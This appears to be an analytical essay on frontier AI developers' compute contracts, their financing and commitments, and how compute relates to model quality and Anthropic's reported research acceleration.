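The remaining $20 billion has to cover every other supplier, so the total can include almost nothing for the 26 gigawatts of chips from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. Jensen Huang has estimated that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information. At that price, 26 gigawatts would cost $1.3 trillion.

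The Nvidia deal has changed the most. Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026) reports that the letter of intent was replaced by the smaller share purchase in early 2026. The share purchase gives OpenAI money but does not by itself commit OpenAI to any number of chips. Patrizio's *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (2026) reports that in August Nvidia also cut its proposed guarantee for an OpenAI data center in Ohio from as much as $250 billion to less than $120 billion.

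The Abilene expansion had its financing in place before it fell through, according to Palladium's *Wiring Capital to Compute* (2026). Oracle has meanwhile raised more money and says the current round of investment is fully funded, according to ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026).

The AMD deal has begun to lead to smaller contracts. In November the cloud company TensorWave agreed to supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of AMD's MI455X chips over six years (Dina, 2026, in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*). If that capacity counts toward the 6 gigawatts in the AMD deal, it makes up about 8% of the total.

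### Anthropic's deals, from announcement to contract

Anthropic's terms are much better known than OpenAI's because Anthropic filed a prospectus on 26 October 2026 and amended it in November. The table compares each deal as first announced with its terms a year or less later.

| Partner | First announced | Terms by November 2026 | Period | Anthropic's way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | up to 1 million TPUs (October 2025) | at least $121.3 billion of cloud spending | April 2026 to July 2033 | only if Google breaches the contract |
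| Microsoft and Nvidia | $30 billion of Azure computing (November 2025) | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Microsoft's breach, or capacity not delivered |
| Fluidstack | $50 billion of US data centers (November 2025) | loans raised for five sites with 1.43 GW | ten-year first lease at one site | – |
| Amazon | over $100 billion, up to 5 GW (April 2026) | at least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | only if Amazon breaches the contract |
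| SpaceX | $1.25 billion a month (May 2026) | up to $120.5 billion | into 2029 | 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Anthropic Direct | – | $125.2 billion of leases, before interest | five years | probably none |

The minimums for the three clouds come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Anthropic owes these amounts whether or not it uses the capacity, and if it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it pays the difference. Spread evenly over the contract terms, the minimums come to about $34 billion a year.

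The Google contract in the table is a hosting agreement from March 2026, so its value is not simply the price of the million TPUs announced five months earlier. Anthropic also expects to take more TPU capacity from 2028 to 2031, at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion, which the prospectus does not include in its table of obligations.

AIStockWire lists $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable. Contracts with the three clouds make up $276.2 billion of this. The remaining $165 billion or so is close to the $161.2 billion of TPU leases through Broadcom, so those leases are probably non-cancelable too.

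### The SpaceX contracts

Anthropic's deal with SpaceX has grown quickly. Bloomberg reported in May that, under the original terms, Anthropic would pay nearly $45 billion through May 2029 (*Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). By June the deal covered about 325,000 GPUs at the two Memphis data centers. In October Anthropic disclosed that it would pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had completed delivery, expected in December (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic and SpaceX*, 2026).

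This is expensive compute. If the 325,000 GPUs consisted of all 230,000 at Colossus 1 and 95,000 Blackwells at Colossus 2, they equalled about 516,000 H100e:

$1.25 billion ÷ (516,000 H100e × 730 hours) ≈ $3.30 per H100e-hour

That is about two and a half times the $1.34 used for Meta's contracts. Anthropic's accounts also suggest a higher price. In the November amendment, Anthropic attributes $5.0 billion of third-quarter costs to short-term compute, which it describes as significantly more expensive than long-term capacity. SpaceX's largest customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, paid SpaceX $5.03 billion in the same quarter.

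Anthropic may be paying for flexibility as well as speed, but SpaceX asked for the short term, according to Elon Musk. After fixed periods ending in January and March 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. If both contracts ended as early as possible, Anthropic would pay for no more than eight months from October 2026:

8 months × $3.1 billion ≈ $25 billion

So at most about a fifth of the $120.5 billion is a firm commitment.

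The larger contract would also leave xAI with less compute for itself. At the June price, $3.1 billion a month rents about 1.3 million H100e, or about 940,000 at the higher price that Google pays SpaceX. xAI owned about 1.75 million H100e in late November and had rented about 280,000 of them to Google, so it would have only 200,000 to 500,000 left unless SpaceX added more chips. Estimates based on the June terms put the remainder at up to a million.

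### Anthropic Direct

Anthropic Direct is Anthropic's name for computing in data centers dedicated to its own use. Partners find the land and power, build the sites and run them, while Anthropic leases the capacity. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Anthropic secures data-center space early and commits to chips later, when it knows better what it needs. Anthropic plans to replace short-term compute with this capacity.

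Anthropic will own very little of the compute it has contracted for. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

AI XPV Platform, a company that investors set up for this one transaction, owns about the first gigawatt of TPUs. It buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). A ranking by owner would therefore count these chips under neither Google nor Anthropic, although Anthropic decides how they are used.

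The $125.2 billion for Anthropic Direct and the $161.2 billion of Broadcom leases may be the same leases, with interest excluded from the first figure and included in the second. An interest rate of about 9% a year would account for the difference. Adding the two figures could therefore count the same leases twice.

### From $542 billion to $900 billion

Press totals for Anthropic's commitments rose by more than half in three weeks, mainly because the reports covered different things.

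| Total | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| up to $750 billion | 21 October | a draft prospectus, including up to $150 billion still in negotiation |
| $542–567 billion | 26 October | $417 billion of deals starting in 2026 and 2027, plus $125–150 billion of later capacity |
| $895.4 billion | 2 November | purchase commitments and leases signed by then |
| $900.9 billion | 10 November | the same, updated |

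Parekh broke down the first total and Forlini reported the second. The October prospectus left the full total blank, so reporters added up the parts they could find. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the first amendment gave the figure. "Substantially all" of that total is for compute and infrastructure.

Leases explain most of the gap. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) put the cloud contracts alone at $475 billion or more. Adding the $321.4 billion of leases that had not started in June gives about $796 billion, if the leases and contracts don't overlap. Leases and contracts signed after June could account for the rest. The increase on 2 November also includes some new spending, because the Google minimum rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in a week.

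About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion total depends on conditions or can be canceled, according to Cape Fear Advisors. For example, the London company Nscale has promised only its best efforts to find financing, and $34.9 billion of a commitment to Lambda lapses if Lambda can't lease the building. Nearly all of this conditional spending falls after September 2027.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects to pay about half of the total, $451.6 billion, before the end of 2030 and the rest from 2031 to 2045.

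### Why announced gigawatts do not add up

As with Meta's plans, deals for chips and deals for buildings often cover the same capacity. Anthropic's first TPU leases cover more than 1 gigawatt of chips, and the five Fluidstack sites that will house Anthropic's systems have 1.43 gigawatts of IT power. Adding the two figures would give over 2.4 gigawatts, which is more than the sites can power. Broadcom's target of 1 gigawatt for Anthropic in 2026 and Google's announcement of up to a million TPUs also cover some of the same chips.

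OpenAI's figures have the same problem on a larger scale. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom would supply chips, while Oracle would supply data centers with chips in them. Adding Oracle's 4.5 gigawatts to the three chip deals gives more than 30 gigawatts. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is "low double-digit" gigawatts, well below that total. The chip deals run beyond 2027, so the forecast does not rule out OpenAI eventually reaching the 26 gigawatts they cover.

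Dollar amounts can be added up a little more reliably. Anthropic has to pay for both its TPUs and the buildings, so the total should include both. But its lease payments also repay the $34.5 billion that AI XPV Platform is borrowing, so adding that debt to the leases counts the same money twice. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors, that financing appears in the filings of four other companies.

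Many gigawatt figures are also maximums. Anthropic's Amazon deal secures up to 5 gigawatts, according to inter.capital's *Meet the Father of Claude*, but the guaranteed spending averages $11 billion a year. At the end of 2025 Anthropic was spending about $13 billion a year on 1.4 gigawatts, or roughly $9 billion per gigawatt:

$11 billion ÷ $9 billion per GW ≈ 1.2 GW

Anthropic's firm commitment to Amazon would pay for about a quarter of the headline 5 gigawatts. Anthropic was already using about 0.7 gigawatts of Trainium2 at the end of 2025, so the commitment implies much less growth than the headline figure does. The money would buy more if prices fell, and Anthropic can spend more than the minimum.

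If Anthropic Direct takes over from SpaceX as planned, the two fleets will overlap only temporarily, or not at all. The Microsoft and SpaceX deals have each grown since their announcement, so adding the old and new figures would count the original amount twice.

### Current spending and future bills

Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $39 billion. The quarter's spending was 58% of its $16.96 billion revenue, up from 48% in the previous quarter. Anthropic's spending has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

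Another $70.7 billion of commitments falls due in the 12 months after September, 1.8 times the current rate of spending. To keep compute at 58 cents per dollar, Anthropic would need:

$70.7 billion ÷ 0.58 ≈ $122 billion of revenue

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came to $68 billion at an annual rate. If growth fell short, the company could still pay for its contracted compute, because it held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before it sold any shares to the public.

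The years after that will be harder:

$451.6 billion − $70.7 billion ≈ $381 billion from October 2027 to the end of 2030

$381 billion ÷ 3.25 years ≈ $117 billion a year

At the same 58 cents, this requires average revenue of about $200 billion a year, which Anthropic would reach if its revenue grew about 50% a year. Revenue grew 47% in the third quarter alone, but the increase of $5.4 billion was smaller than the previous quarter's $6.8 billion, so growth has started to slow.

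OpenAI's position looks tighter. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) put its revenue at just over $40 billion a year in August. *OpenAI's $50B Revenue Plateau Sparks Selloff Across Nvidia* (Prior, 2026) reported in December that revenue had levelled off at about $50 billion. OpenAI is therefore spending roughly as much on compute as it receives in revenue.

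What would the larger fleet cost? OpenAI's capacity averaged about 1.1 gigawatts in 2025 if it grew steadily, so its $16.3 billion paid about $14.5 billion per gigawatt. At that price, $50 billion would take OpenAI to almost 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, in line with the outside forecasts of 5 to 6 gigawatts that Epoch AI cites. Epoch AI takes 12 gigawatts as an example of "low double-digit" capacity:

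12 GW × $14.5 billion ≈ $174 billion a year

Even at Anthropic's cost of about $9 billion per gigawatt, OpenAI's bill would be about $110 billion, more than twice its revenue. The Oracle contract alone averages $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI's whole compute budget for 2026.

### Will lenders pay for the gap?

Epoch AI argues that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit, and uses Anthropic as a test case. Investors have committed nearly $50 billion of debt to the data-center programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. They arranged much of it before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026.

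In these deals, a supplier backs the loan. Broadcom backs $30 billion of the $34.5 billion for TPUs. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. It then covers what the lenders are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion. Google similarly backs the $15.2 billion that developers borrowed to build the Fluidstack sites. Neither company has to provide the money upfront.

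Broadcom's support lowers the interest rate on the largest part of the TPU debt, $24 billion, which pays 5.75%. Another $4.5 billion has no support and pays 8.5%. The difference somewhat overstates the value of the guarantee, because the unsupported lenders are also last in line for repayment. Their loans are the best evidence that investors will take some risk on Anthropic itself. Broadcom and its partners hope to use the same structure for more than 20 gigawatts by 2028.

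Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also said that the company plans its commitments around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, so it expects about a 90% chance of growing faster. If its forecasts are sound, that would leave a large margin of safety.

There is also good reason for doubt, because Anthropic's customers can mostly reduce their use or leave at short notice, as Kahn points out, while Anthropic can't leave its largest cloud contracts. In June its customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, which would cover about eight weeks of the compute payments now due over the coming year. A price war between developers could also strain its finances, even if demand kept growing.

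Supplier support also concentrates risk. Broadcom sells the chips, guarantees the debt and relies on Anthropic for future orders, so a fall in demand for AI would hurt its sales just when lenders called on its guarantee. Nvidia's retreat in Ohio, nine days after Epoch AI published its argument, suggests that suppliers will give only limited support. Musk wrote in October that lenders had almost stopped funding companies that depend on AI data centers for their revenue. He has an interest in saying so, since SpaceX competes with those companies for tenants. Oracle's fundraising a few weeks later shows that large borrowers could still raise money.

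For the next year or so, the evidence on Anthropic favours Epoch AI's view. That view fits OpenAI less well, whose revenue has stalled while its commitments keep growing. If money runs short, the first result would probably be a smaller or later build-out, because much of the planned capacity is optional or depends on other parties' borrowing. The neoclouds would probably suffer before the hyperscalers. Mark Moerdler, an analyst at Bernstein, sees limited near-term contract risk for OpenAI's large cloud providers but more for companies that mainly rent out compute (EconoTimes' *Analyst Sees Limited Near-Term Contract Risk for OpenAI's Cloud Providers* (2026)).

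## Does holding more compute go with having better models?

Developers with more compute generally have better models, but the link is loose. Every developer with a leading model uses a great deal of compute, and Chinese developers with about a tenth as much have stayed some months behind. Among the leaders, the developer with more compute doesn't always have the better model. Anthropic had the highest-scoring model in November 2026, although it was using about a third less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025.

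### Three versions of the claim

"Compute wins" can mean several things, and different evidence would count against each.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| A developer needs a large fleet to reach the frontier | A top model from a developer with a small fraction of the leaders' compute |
| More compute raises a developer's rank, other things being equal | Developers that repeatedly add compute faster than their rivals without gaining on them |
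| Compute alone fixes the rank | One clear case of a developer ahead of a rival with more compute |

The claim that more compute raises a developer's rank is the hardest to test, because firms always differ in more than compute. Those other differences are smaller within a family of models that one developer trains at several sizes with the same methods. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) compares training compute with the length of task a model can complete, in Meta's Llama 3.1 family and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. On logarithmic scales the relationship is close to a straight line, with about the same slope in both families. So more training compute makes better models when the methods stay fixed. This doesn't show whether firms with more chips use them for more training.

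### Five developers, two rankings

Epoch AI's estimates of compute used at the end of 2025 cover five frontier developers. Bogaart and colleagues report model quality as scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. On 11 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 174, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 169.

The evidence for the other three places is weaker. In May, Epoch AI judged that Google DeepMind was behind the top two in agentic coding (long programming tasks that a model does on its own) and that Meta was still trying to catch up. Putting xAI last is a guess.

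| Developer | Compute used, end of 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval | Compute rank | Model rank | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Meta's lab | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 5 | 5 | 0 |

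Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The squared differences add up to 6, and for five developers:

1 − (6 × 6) ÷ (5 × (5² − 1)) = 1 − 36 ÷ 120 = 0.7

That correlation is weak evidence because it covers only five developers. They can be ranked in 120 ways, and 14 of those match the compute ranking at least this closely, so chance alone would produce such a result about 12% of the time. The usual threshold is 5%, which requires a correlation of at least 0.9 with five developers.

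The rankings are also uncertain. If xAI's models are better than Meta's, the correlation is 0.6, and depending on the order of the bottom three, it could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.7. The compute intervals overlap, so the compute ranking could be different too. If Anthropic was using more than DeepMind, the correlation rises to 0.9. If DeepMind was using more than OpenAI, and Meta's lab more than Anthropic, it falls to 0.3.

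A single release can affect the correlation as much as any of this. Until Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra held the record, and Epoch AI gave it a 72% chance of being more capable than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Ranking OpenAI first and Anthropic second would have given a correlation of 0.9. The release lowered it to 0.7 in a day, although the companies' compute holdings hadn't changed.

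With owned compute the sign flips. Google comes first, Meta second and xAI third, while OpenAI and Anthropic own almost nothing and share the last two places, at rank 4.5 each:

4 + 4 + 4 + 6.25 + 12.25 = 30.5

1 − (6 × 30.5) ÷ 120 ≈ −0.53

(A version of the formula that allows for the tie gives −0.56.) The two developers with the best models rent their compute, so a ranking of owners leaves out nearly all of it. The negative result doesn't mean that owning chips makes models worse.

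### Anthropic's lead

Anthropic is the clearest evidence that compute alone doesn't determine how developers' models rank. Epoch AI considers it almost certain that Anthropic had much less compute than OpenAI in 2025. But developers also use some of their compute to serve customers, which does little to improve the next model.

OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between serving users and research and development (R&D), which includes training. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and less than a third of that went on serving customers, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. If the same division applied to its fleet at the end of 2025, and the rest all went to R&D:

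OpenAI: 1.74 million × 50% ≈ 870,000 H100e for R&D

Anthropic: 1.19 million × 67% ≈ 790,000 H100e for R&D

Anthropic's disadvantage shrinks from 32% to 9%, and a 9% gap is much smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. The comparison is rough because the two splits come from different periods, but Anthropic may have had no real disadvantage in the compute that improves models.

Anthropic had also been catching up in compute. Epoch AI estimates that it had only 209,000 H100e at the end of 2024. Its compute then grew 5.7-fold in a year, compared with about 4.5-fold for OpenAI and just under fourfold for DeepMind. Anthropic added compute fastest of the three and also rose to the top of the capability ranking, as one would expect if compute raises a developer's rank. Its compute has kept growing since. Josh You writes in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the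 company spent only $433 million on compute in 2023, about 1% of its current annual rate.

That makes the end of 2025 an awkward date for the comparison. A model released in November 2026 took many months of experiments and training, while both fleets grew quickly. If Anthropic spends as much in the fourth quarter as in the third, its 2026 bill will be about 57% of the $50 billion OpenAI planned to spend, up from 42% in 2025.

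Anthropic still suffered from having less compute than it needed. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's servers couldn't keep up with demand and that paying customers were running into usage limits and outages. A developer can protect its research by giving customers worse service, but only as long as they tolerate it.

### Meta and xAI

Meta's models are weaker than you would expect from the compute it owns. At the end of 2025, it owned more compute than OpenAI or Anthropic was using. Its recommendation systems used about half of the compute it had running, but that explains only part of the gap. Meta's AI lab had an estimated 248,000 H100e at the end of 2024, slightly more than Anthropic, and only 16% less than Anthropic a year later.

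Delay may explain some of the difference. Meta rebuilt its lab and hired many new researchers during 2025, and it completed the first phase of Prometheus only in 2026. But the lab's earlier work suggests it had problems that more chips wouldn't have fixed. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) mentions reports that Meta considered abandoning Llama 4 Behemoth in favour of a new closed model.

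xAI built its fleet very quickly, and by late November 2026 it owned about as much compute as OpenAI had been using eleven months earlier. Its models did not rise to match. Epoch AI thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for the amount of compute that went into training them. xAI also rents out so much of its capacity that its ownership total is now a poor guide to what its own researchers can use.

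### A tenth of the compute, some months behind

Chinese developers are the best test of whether good models require a lot of compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two of the leading Chinese developers, combined. Yet Chinese models have not fallen far behind. Epoch AI's researchers recently used GLM 5.3, a Zhipu model that anyone can download, to break into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

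Better methods are one possible explanation. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates that algorithmic progress reduces the training compute needed for a given result by about 3.5 times a year. At that rate, a tenfold disadvantage takes almost two years to make up:

3.5^1.84 ≈ 10

If Chinese developers had a tenth of the leaders' training compute and equally good methods, they should be about 22 months behind. They are closer than that, so something must be narrowing the gap.

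According to Epoch AI, Chinese developers might invent better methods, but the leaders have more compute for experiments and pay researchers much more. A junior research scientist earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Chinese developers might also copy the leaders' methods, as several developers did within months of OpenAI's first reasoning model, but the leaders can copy theirs too.

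The most convincing candidate is distillation, which here means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into a smaller Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, the smaller model scored 94.3% on a mathematics benchmark, against 97.3% for R1. The gap was wider on difficult science questions, where it scored 62.1% against 71.5%. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute needed for a model that is good at everything by a factor of several, but not by a factor of ten.

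Distillation also needs a stronger model to learn from, and somebody has to pay to train that model. So a developer seems to need a large fleet to build the best models, but not to stay close behind them. Epoch AI doesn't rule out a breakthrough that could change this. DeepSeek-R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on some benchmarks with roughly a tenth of the training compute, if Epoch AI's speculative figure for o1 is right.

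Anthropic leads even though OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much total compute at the end of 2025. At the 3.5-fold rate, methods less than four months ahead would be enough to cancel that advantage. But nobody knows the rate of algorithmic progress well. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, changing some of the assumptions behind the estimates could move them by almost a factor of ten. Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may be better data, or a few innovations that help most at large scale. In the latter case, the developer with the most compute gains the most from the same idea, so methods and compute aren't separate causes.

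### Good models also buy chips

Compute and model quality would go together even if more compute didn't improve models, because successful models bring in the money that pays for chips. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. It reached $65 billion by July, according to Financial Times figures quoted by Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*. Much of Anthropic's new capacity, including the SpaceX contracts, came after that growth began.

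*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025. Investors were paying for the chips before customer revenue could cover them. A year later, the spending was down to 55% of revenue. Compute therefore came before revenue in the first period and after it in the second, so data from a single date can't show which came first.

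Meta and xAI help a little in judging whether compute leads to better models or better models lead to more compute, because their compute didn't depend on having successful models. Meta paid for its chips with advertising revenue, and xAI relied on Elon Musk's ability to raise money. Both bought a lot of compute, and neither took the lead. If compute were the main cause of good models, these two should have done better, so some of the correlation among the other developers probably exists because successful models helped them get more chips. Two companies are weak evidence, however, and both may still catch up.

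Developers with more compute may also have better researchers, because people who want to train large models tend to go where the chips are, and the firms with the most money can afford both chips and researchers. Any link between compute and model quality may therefore be partly due to the quality of the staff.

### Does research compute explain Anthropic's acceleration?

The question of what makes models better also arises within a single company, Anthropic. METR, a group that evaluates AI models and their risks, spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. Its estimate of the speed-up ranges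 from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other developers' models are included.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* had suggested an unusually large increase in training compute as one possible explanation for Anthropic's earlier jump in capability, and METR's conclusion weakens that explanation. But outsiders can't check METR's reasoning because, according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's researchers found most informative.

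Training is only one use of research chips. Developers also run large numbers of experiments to find out which ideas work, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gave this compute too little credit. The argument uses a simple model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

Suppose AI makes Anthropic's researchers four times as productive. They now have four times as many ideas to test, so the company has good reason to give them four times as much compute:

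4^0.55 × 4^0.45 ≈ 2.1 × 1.9 ≈ 4

Progress is then four times as fast, but AI's help with the labor accounts for only 55% of the gain (on a logarithmic scale) and the extra compute for 45%. Applying that division to METR's 80% gives:

AI assistance: 80% × 55% = 44%

R&D compute: 80% × 45% = 36%

The remaining 20% is unexplained. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, includes these figures and the weak points that Tadepalli acknowledges. It also quotes one of the Anthropic researchers METR interviewed, who felt "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute".

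The argument's most important weak point is its assumption that each additional chip costs Anthropic the same as the last one. If chips get more expensive as the company buys more, it will buy fewer, and AI's share of the credit is larger. Tadepalli calculates that this share returns to 80% only if the cost of additional compute rises about 2.5-fold each time the amount of compute doubles.

Anthropic's contracts suggest that the cost rose, but more slowly than that. Anthropic pays SpaceX about 2.5 times as much per H100e-hour as a typical long contract costs. Its compute has been growing about fourfold a year, which is two doublings. If the whole price rise happened in one year, the price rose about 1.6-fold per doubling of compute (1.6 × 1.6 ≈ 2.5). On these rough numbers, AI's share would be between Tadepalli's 44% and METR's 80%.

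Another objection is that Anthropic may not have been able to move compute to research quickly enough. Tadepalli replies that this would explain METR's figure only if the company had made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a full year, which seems slow for a developer that must think about compute constantly. METR's figure would also hold if labor mattered far more than the model assumes, with weights of about 90 for labor and 10 for compute. But developers spend less on staff than on research compute, which suggests that compute matters more than labor if they spend on each in proportion to its value.

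Compute was already growing quickly before progress accelerated, so it can explain the acceleration only if its growth sped up too. Anthropic's reported compute spending rose 2.7-fold in 2025, from $2.5 billion to $6.8 billion, and will rise at least 4.2-fold in 2026 if the fourth quarter matches the third. Spending growth did speed up, but some of the extra money went on higher prices and on serving customers.

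Part of the disagreement is about how to assign credit. If the extra experiments were only worth running because AI had made ideas easier to generate, METR could reasonably credit their results to AI. The distinction still matters for policy, because a limit on research compute would slow progress a good deal if Tadepalli is right, and less if AI assistance accounts for most of the progress.

### What Anthropic has published about its research compute

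Anthropic has released some figures on how it divides this compute. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and where the compute goes. For the week of 13 to 20 July, AI-driven research used about 12% of Anthropic's R&D compute and safety work used about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

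The 12% doesn't contradict METR's 80%, because the 12% is a share of the chips and the 80% is a share of the speed-up. An experiment led by a human researcher can still run on code that Claude wrote. The percentages also don't settle the argument with Tadepalli, which depends on how fast total R&D compute grew. Anthropic described how it divided that compute in one week but didn't say how much there was.

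### The case for publishing training compute

Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, argues that developers should start by publishing the compute they used to train each model. They already calculate this figure for regulators, so they could publish it immediately. Outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30, and about half of the models in the dataset Ritchie uses have no estimate. Most of the models without one are frontier models. A 30-fold error equals 2.7 years of algorithmic progress at a rate of 3.5 times a year, which is enough to hide almost any difference between developers.

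If developers published each model's training compute, outsiders could compare dozens of models instead of five developers and see which developers get more capability from the same amount. They could also find out whether Anthropic took the lead with less training compute than OpenAI or by putting a larger share of its compute into training, whether Chinese developers really train with a tenth as much compute, and whether METR is right that training compute doesn't explain Anthropic's acceleration. Ritchie wants the figures mainly for forecasting, because progress that comes mostly from compute can go only as fast as companies can build chip factories, data centers and power grids, while progress from better methods has far fewer limits.

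A comment under Ritchie's post objects that companies could count operations differently, and that an operation on an old chip isn't equivalent to one on a new system. An agreed counting rule would fix most of that. The larger limitation is that developers use most of their R&D compute for experiments, not the final training run, so a developer could publish an exact figure for every model and still reveal little about how much compute it took to learn how to train them.
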